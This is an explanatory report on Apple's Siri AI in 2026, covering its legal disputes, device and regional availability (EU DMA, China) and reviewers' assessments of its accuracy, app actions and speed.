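The relationship worsened on 10 July, when Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to build its own hardware, according to ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). ChatGPT was still in Siri when iOS 27 came out.

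### The xAI lawsuit and the other providers

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025 over the ChatGPT deal, accusing them of conspiring to protect their dominance. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), xAI said Apple had turned down its request to integrate Grok.

Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was not exclusive. Apple's lawyers told the court it was "widely known" that Apple intended to work with other chatbots, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). More than a year later, ChatGPT is still the only chatbot in Siri. Several articles in March reported that OpenAI would lose its exclusive position, and it did have one in practice, even if the contract never promised it. Releasing Extensions would give Apple a better answer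 to xAI, especially if Apple included Grok.

OpenAI repeated its complaints about the Siri deal in a filing in the same case, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). The complaints help OpenAI's defense, because a deal that brought in few customers is less likely to have harmed a competitor. But OpenAI had made similar complaints to Bloomberg four months earlier, so it probably didn't invent them for the court.

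Anthropic and Google do not appear to have commented publicly on Extensions, although Gurman reported that both had discussed it with Apple. Joining could put their chatbots in front of a huge number of iPhone owners, but they also now know how disappointed OpenAI was with the same opportunity.

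## When was the new Siri released, and who cannot use it?

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 as an English-only beta. Many people with iOS 27 still can't use it. Some have an iPhone that is too old. Others live in the European Union, where Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads because of a dispute over competition law. Apple has not released it in China at all.

### From the announcement to the release

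Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June, and developers could test it the same day on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. Public betas were due in July and the finished software in the fall, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More* reported that the first public beta arrived in July, but people had to join a waitlist to try Siri AI.

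At its iPhone event on 9 September, Apple set the release for the following Monday. It also promised to add five languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. MacRumors (2026) reported that iOS 27.2 added new languages on 26 October. The five promised languages did not include German, Italian or Chinese, although Apple Intelligence supports all three. Gizmodo expected other languages to follow.

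The early reception was interested but not ecstatic. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) called the announcement pivotal for a company trying to overcome years of AI setbacks. Investors seem to have been lukewarm. In July, Engadget called the test version of Siri AI "practical but plain," but closer to the personal helper Apple had promised years before.

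### Why some iPhones are too old

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27*. Owners of the oldest phones still get some benefit from it. In Apple's own tests on an iPhone 11 Pro Max, apps opened up to 30% faster. But Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and its more expressive voices and better dictation need a newer phone still.

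| iPhone | Siri AI | Expressive voices and better dictation |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 to iPhone 14, iPhone 15 and 15 Plus | No | No |
| iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models, iPhone 17 | Yes | No |
| iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max | Yes | Yes |

These limits can seem arbitrary, because the iPhone 15 and 15 Pro went on sale on the same day in 2023 but only the Pro can run Siri AI.

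The main reason is probably memory. Apple doesn't advertise how much memory iPhones have, but the iPhone 15 has 6 GB, the phones in the second row have 8 GB, and those in the third have 12 GB. For other devices, Apple says the better dictation needs an iPad with an M4 chip or later, or a Mac with an M3 chip or later, with at least 12 GB of memory in either case. A MacBook Air with an M3 chip and 8 GB can therefore run Siri AI, but without the new voices or dictation.

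At 2 bits per parameter, Apple's basic on-device model would take up about 0.75 GB. The advanced model and its safety checks took up about 2 GB in Simon's tests on a Mac. That would be a quarter of the memory in an 8 GB phone and a sixth in a 12 GB phone. Older chips are also slower, which may matter.

Apple could run every request from an older phone on a server, as most chatbot apps do, but that would cost Apple more and send more personal data off the phone. Apple also has an interest in selling new iPhones, although it hasn't given that as a reason.

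Most other recent Apple devices qualify, including every Mac with an M1 chip or later. An Apple Watch also needs a compatible iPhone nearby. Apple's two main press releases on 8 June differed on which watches could run Siri AI. The one about Siri listed the Series 10 and later, while Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) also included the Series 9.

### What the EU requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places extra duties on "gatekeepers," large companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 6(7), which covers operating systems, requires gatekeepers to let other companies use, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that their own services use. Fines for breaking the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

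If Apple releases Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, it has to give competing assistants equivalent access to the phone, provided the user agrees. An assistant from OpenAI or the French company Mistral could then look up a hotel booking in someone's email and text the address to a friend. Siri's existing ChatGPT extension can do far less than this.

### Apple's case

Apple objects in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it would have to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to the device. Such a system could read and send messages, buy things and act in any app without the user's ongoing supervision. Apple adds that security researchers have already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

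The risk is real because competing assistants would also be open to prompt injection. Apple can build safeguards into Siri and Private Cloud Compute, but it would have a much harder time checking what happens on a competitor's servers. User consent is also an imperfect safeguard, because someone who taps "Allow" may share private messages from friends who never agreed to it.

Apple says it designed an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected that plan and all the company's other proposals.

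Apple's dispute with the EU over the DMA predates Siri AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple asked the EU to repeal the law in September 2025, and that the Commission replied it had "absolutely no intention" of doing so. If the law stayed, Apple (2025) wanted an independent agency to enforce it and EU data protection and cybersecurity agencies to have a say in relevant cases. The second request seems reasonable, since much of the disagreement over Siri AI is about security engineering.

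### The Commission's reply

The day after the announcement, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products." He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which the Commission could not grant, just as a police officer could not excuse a driver from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

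The Commission's main concern is that rivals could lose ground during those 18 months. If Apple had launched Siri AI in September 2026 on those terms, some competitors might not have had full access until March 2028. By then, many people would have got used to Siri and saved a long history of conversations in it. Even a better assistant could have trouble attracting them, and investors might be reluctant to fund one in the meantime. The think tank Bruegel (2026) has also made an economic case for giving rival assistants equal access.

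Article 6(7) of the law allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the operating system, if it can justify them. Regnier said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Apple also has a clear conflict of interest if it alone decides what its competitors can safely do.

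Apple says it offered a solution, while the Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law. Both may be describing the same plan, because what Apple calls a gradual rollout would be an exemption to a competitor. Neither side appears to have published the technical details, so outsiders can't judge whether Trusted System Agent would eventually have given competitors equal access.

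### How the Commission treated Google

The closest comparison is Android. On 16 July 2026, the Commission set binding rules for how Google must open Android to assistants that compete with Gemini. The rules cover 11 functions, including voice activation and actions across apps, and Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, BTW Media reported.

Five features are available only to companies that pass Google's certification process, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision. This weakens Apple's claim that the DMA would force it to open iPhones without essential protections, because the Commission was willing to let Google vet companies before giving them access to some features.

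But the decision also gives Apple a fair complaint about timing. Google has just over a year to make the changes, and Gemini can stay on European phones in the meantime. The process began in January 2026 with the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* and will take about 18 months, which is as long as Apple asked for.

The cases differ in that Gemini was already on Android phones when the proceedings began, and the Commission set the terms and the deadline itself. Still, a similar arrangement for Apple, with certification for sensitive features and a firm timetable, looks like a plausible compromise. The Commission would probably have to accept some delay for competitors, and Apple less control over the terms.

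### Why Macs are different

The DMA applies only to services the Commission has designated, which for Apple are iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. The Commission has not designated macOS or the Vision Pro's operating system, so Apple can offer Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro without giving competitors the same access.

As a result, someone in Paris with a new iPhone and a MacBook can ask Siri AI on the Mac to find a restaurant that a friend recommended by text. If she asks on her iPhone, where she probably received the text, she gets the older Siri.

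Pixel Envy thought the Mac launch was hard to reconcile with Apple's security argument, because Macs already place fewer restrictions on software than iPhones do. The criticism is reasonable but doesn't fully answer Apple, whose stated worry is having to give other companies' assistants deep access. Apple has no such obligation on the Mac.

Apple also gave conflicting information about watches. In its main announcement, it said that Apple Watch users in the EU would get Siri AI, but in its statement on the DMA, it said they would not, because the watch depends on an iPhone that has Siri AI. The second version is more convincing because it gives a reason.

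Being in an EU country does not always seem to block Siri AI. The MacStories reviewer used it on an iPhone in Italy over the summer. Apple may also consider the country of a user's Apple Account, as it did when it first restricted Apple Intelligence in the EU.

### Where the dispute stands

Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. Both sides called the conversation constructive, but neither said what they had agreed, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) highlighted the Commission's public answers about Siri AI, which gave a very different account from Apple's. In those answers, the Commission said it would keep talking to Apple.

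Apple does not appear to have announced an EU release for the iPhone or iPad by early December. An agreement is still possible. Apple also held back the first Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones in 2024, then released them there in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple has given no target date this time.

Meanwhile, Europeans can see what they are missing more easily than what they might gain. Markeviciute (2026) wrote that the delay had turned the DMA into a consumer issue, and asked what measurable benefits the law had brought. The Commission cites, among other examples, Mozilla's report that Firefox use on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after Apple had to show people a choice of browsers. It will be harder to show a similar benefit for AI assistants until competitors have the access they are supposed to get.

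### China

Apple said in June that Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. Unlike in the EU, it made no exception for Macs.

China regulates AI services regardless of the device they run on. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The company is also responsible for keeping banned political content out of the answers.

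Getting Siri AI approved is especially difficult because Apple built its models with Google, whose main services are blocked in mainland China, and the most capable model runs in Google's data centers. Apple would probably have to replace at least that model with a Chinese one. Alibaba is a possible partner. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China.

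To use a different model, Apple would need to make it work with Siri's app actions and personal data, and decide where to run it and whether outsiders could still check the privacy protections. Apple had not announced a launch in China by late November.

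## How well does the new Siri work?

Reviewers mostly think Siri AI is much better than the older Siri. It is good at finding forgotten details in a user's email or notes and at answering everyday questions. It is less dependable at doing things in apps, and several people have found it slow at simple jobs like setting a timer.

These findings come mainly from technology writers who tried Siri AI on their own devices. Some used the summer's test versions, so Apple may have fixed the problems they found. Even reports on the released version can go out of date quickly. For example, the blogger podfeet (2026) found in *Siri Successes and Failures* that opening an old Siri conversation on a Mac sometimes also opened other apps' windows, but this had stopped by the end of October.

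### David Pogue's 125 requests

The technology writer David Pogue used the test version all summer. When the final version came out in September, he gave it 125 requests to see how often it got them right. The requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" He published the results in his newsletter that week.

Pogue called the new Siri a "life changer" and thought it could replace most Google searches and most uses of ChatGPT or Claude. Snell, who runs the Apple site Six Colors, agreed that it "really works." He reported some surprising successes and "a few failures," and thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

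A trial like this is useful for showing that Siri can handle a kind of request, and a cluster of similar failures shows where Siri is weak. It is much less useful for predicting how often Siri will fail an ordinary user. If 10 of the 125 requests (8%) had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, even if Pogue had picked the requests at random from everything people ask Siri.

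He chose them himself, though, which probably matters more. Suppose Siri gets 95% of personal questions right but only 60% of app actions. A reviewer who tries four questions for every action would report a success rate of 88%. Someone who mostly wants actions, and asks for four of them for every question, would get what they wanted only 67% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

Reusing old questions is one way to limit this problem. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated requests on the first test version of iOS 27 that its writer had tried on the older Siri in 2018. One was for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office." The older Siri had always had trouble with the office part, but the new one handled the request flawlessly. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, although a few old requests can't cover much of what Siri now does.

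Later in September, Pogue (2026) published *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, a log of about 24 hours of his own use. It describes 14 requests, two of which failed by his account. He picked a hectic day of travel to show Siri's potential, so this isn't a typical day either. But he made most of the requests because he needed something, often in a hurry, which makes the log more realistic than a list of test questions.

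### Other long-term tests

Federico Viticci used the test version every day for a month before writing his July column for MacStories. He thought Siri AI was much better than the old Siri and would probably be a huge success, but he didn't think it was for him. He had spent the first two weeks trying to make it replace Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other long tasks, and decided that was the wrong thing to ask of it.

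In *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) says he mostly uses AI in place of web searches and guesses that this makes him a typical iPhone user. After more than a month with the test version, he was happy with all three improvements he had wanted most.

The two men may not disagree much about the software. Viticci also expected casual users to like it, and Christoffel wasn't trying to do the kind of work Viticci does with Codex.

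Two other bloggers wrote about the released version in September. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, was impressed, while davep (2026), in *Siri is broken*, partly regretted upgrading.

| Reviewer | Version | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogue | Released | 125 requests, then a log of one busy day | Very favorable |
| MacStories | Test versions | A month of daily use | Mixed |
| Christoffel | Test versions | More than a month of casual use | Very favorable |
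| podfeet | Released | Notes on successes and failures | Mixed |
| Heer | Released | Everyday use | Favorable, but slow at some tasks |
| davep | Released | Mainly timers and reminders on a watch | Very unfavorable |

### Personal questions

Siri AI is probably most useful when someone needs a detail they know they have somewhere. When a hotel clerk asked Pogue for his loyalty number while people waited behind him, he asked Siri for it instead of searching his notes, and Siri gave it to him. On the same trip, he wanted the name of a barbecue restaurant from his last visit to Austin, and Siri identified it from his photos.

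podfeet was recording a video about an app called Blip and vaguely remembered having donated to it. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation. In another case, nobody even had to ask. While podfeet was phoning a Las Vegas hotel about a reservation, the confirmation number appeared on the iPhone's screen before anyone picked up.

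Siri did worse when Pogue asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook, saying it couldn't find any. Pogue had not named Cook in his photo library, which probably explains the failure. When he asked for photos of himself at Apple Park, Siri found them.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss. Pogue knew what he was looking for, so he tried again, but someone who asks whether they paid a bill might reasonably take "I couldn't find any" to mean they hadn't.

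Viticci had much more trouble. Siri reliably found recent text messages but struggled with older ones. When he asked when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer, it missed the email with the answer and found only a general mention of a colleague recharging after a break. He wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples.

Apple may have improved the search between his column in July and Pogue's tests in September. The Blip email was more than a year old when Siri found it, so the released version can find at least some older material. But the questions also differed, and Pogue's may have been easier. A loyalty number is usually in one place with a clear label, whereas an email about a summer break may never use the words "time off." Viticci also wondered whether Apple's index could handle dozens of apps and several years of content, and a few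 successful searches aren't enough to tell.

### Actions in apps

The simplest actions can work very well. At dinner in Austin, a server used Pogue's phone to take a picture of him and his wife. Pogue said "Send this to Nicki," and Siri sent it. Viticci used Siri to create a note in seconds in Drafts, an independent writing app whose developer had added support for Siri AI early.

A Gizmodo writer who spent a month with the test version gave Siri a harder task, asking it in one command to find things Dad likes and draft an email to Mom suggesting one for Father's Day. Siri found that the writer had considered AirPods 4 as a gift and drafted the email, but missed the part about sending it to Mom.

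The more common complaint is that the same request works only some of the time. podfeet often asks Siri to send messages through the Telegram app while out walking. Siri usually does it, but has sometimes replied that it "can't send a Telegram." Siri also usually creates reminders when asked, but occasionally tells podfeet to unlock the iPhone first. podfeet was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch each time and could find no pattern.

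Viticci found similar problems in Apple's own apps during the summer. Siri gave him an empty list when he asked for the notes in a folder, and told him that a note contained no links when it did. When he asked for his overdue reminders, Siri omitted some, apologized when he pointed this out, and then did the same thing again.

The older Siri could do far less, but people could at least learn which commands worked. An assistant that sends a message on Monday and refuses on Tuesday is harder to depend on, especially for someone walking or driving who can't easily check the screen. Viticci found that Siri also sometimes said it could do things it couldn't, which makes this problem worse.

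### General knowledge

Pogue and his friends guessed that the three old women in Greek mythology who shared one eye were the Muses or the Furies. Siri correctly identified them as the Graeae and gave their names. It also found the date of Pogue's son's family weekend at Brown University and offered to add it to Pogue's calendar.

Others have found it good enough to use in place of a chatbot for questions like these. One blogger now asks Siri first when a trivia question comes up, because it is more convenient than opening ChatGPT (*The New Siri AI*). Gizmodo's writer used it to summarize a basketball player's championship season and to get a shrimp scampi recipe without the recipe site's ads.

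Pogue's most memorable failure with Siri came when he left a conference session hungry and asked for "the closest food of any kind." Siri sent him to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away, which turned out to be a vending machine inside a locked federal building. He ended up running another block to his hotel. The distance may well have been right, but he couldn't have known the answer was useless until he got there.

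Siri can also give different answers to the same question. When Viticci typed a request for the latest single by Phoebe Bridgers, he got a record from two years earlier, but when he asked aloud, the answer was correct. A reviewer who tries each question once may therefore report a success or a failure that wouldn't happen again.

Some test versions had more basic faults. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported getting an error message instead of an answer when asking for the next Friday the 13th. Another user said they had seen the same problem since the first test version.

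lmnt.me's *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl* objects to judging Siri by trivia at all. It criticizes John Gruber for asking Siri who won particular sports championships, on the grounds that few people use Siri this way and that there is no end to such questions. This is a fair point about obscure questions that reviewers choose because they are easy to mark. But people do ask Siri about Greek myths over dinner, and now that it answers in fluent sentences, it matters more whether the facts are right.

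### Voice and speed

Viticci thought the new expressive voices sounded great, especially when Siri read out or summarized notifications. Pogue corrected a dictated message by telling Siri to change "except" to "accept" instead of moving the cursor and retyping the word.

Reviewers disagree about how well Siri handles longer conversations. Tom's Guide's reviewer found in June that Siri lacked the fluid back-and-forth of Google's Gemini Live or Meta AI and often stumbled on follow-up questions. Techlicious called the test version a clear step up, mainly because it could follow what the user was saying. *The New Siri AI* described Apple's dictation as still a bit behind.

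Speed is the clearest weakness of the released version, and three people noticed it independently:

- davep sets timers and reminders by speaking to an Apple Watch. The older Siri did this almost instantly. The new one took around 20 seconds at best, and more often didn't work at all.
- podfeet opens the garage door by voice when nearly home. Siri now takes 5 to 10 seconds to pass on the command, and sometimes doesn't notice it.
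- Heer waits several seconds for Siri to pause whatever is playing.

Interpreting a request with a language model probably takes longer than matching it to a fixed command, and some requests also have to go to a server. On the watch, Siri AI also depends on a nearby iPhone. That fits one of the error messages davep saw, which said the main device wasn't available. But Pogue got the right answer when he asked his watch for his flight time while packing.

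These delays offset some of the time Siri saves elsewhere. Viticci estimated that identifying a ship took five seconds with the Siri camera, compared with 20 to 30 in ChatGPT. One of davep's slow timers would cancel out that saving.

### Comparisons with ChatGPT and other assistants

Viticci argued in July that Siri AI was a serious threat to OpenAI because it could draw away ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of free users. He thought Apple's models were worse than the one that ran free ChatGPT at the time, and he compared them to models from two years earlier. But he thought they were good enough for casual questions, and people can reach Siri from any app by voice, text or camera. He saw little reason for casual users to open a separate chatbot if Siri's answers were about as useful.

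He also had doubts about this. He thought people in the technology industry tended to underestimate everyone else, and that ordinary users would notice if ChatGPT was more useful.

Christoffel's experience and the one described in *The New Siri AI* support his argument, since Siri replaced other tools for at least some of both writers' questions. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* tested Siri on five jobs that its writer normally does with ChatGPT's voice mode, and the writer was surprised by how good Siri was. But the threat is limited for now, because Siri AI doesn't run on older iPhones, on Android phones or on iPhones in the EU. The threat also seems weaker for people who use ChatGPT for longer work. When Siri failed to find the dates of the MacStories summer break, Viticci tried ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, which gave him a full breakdown of the weeks in one minute.

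That was a single question on a test version, and five jobs chosen by one writer aren't enough to rank two assistants either. A sound comparison would give every assistant the same long list of requests, fixed in advance, and repeat each request several times. The graders wouldn't know which assistant wrote each answer. This would be fairly easy for general knowledge but much harder for personal questions, because the other assistants can't search everything that Siri can on an iPhone. A tester would have to decide whether to count that extra access as an unfair advantage or as the main reason to use Siri.

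### Use and satisfaction

Snell and Heer had trouble remembering to use the new Siri, and Pogue warned readers they would need time to get used to it. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, explains why. For years he asked Siri only to set timers and reminders, play music and send messages while driving, because its failures had discouraged him from trying anything else. Heer added that people would also have to get over 15 years of distrust.

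Low expectations may have made the reviews more favorable. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *I used Siri AI to plan my entire weekend* says Siri did "way more than I expected," and TechRadar had a similar reaction. Someone who expects very little can be pleasantly surprised by an assistant and still not choose it over ChatGPT.

None of this is good evidence of how many iPhone owners use Siri AI or how satisfied they are. Technology writers, unlike most people, try new features as part of their job. A representative survey would be much better evidence, especially if it covered what people had used Siri for in the past week as well as whether they liked it.

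The answers might depend a lot on how people used the older Siri. Someone who had given up on it loses nothing when setting a timer takes 20 seconds, and may be delighted when Siri finds a hotel number. davep used it every day for a few small jobs, which are now slower.
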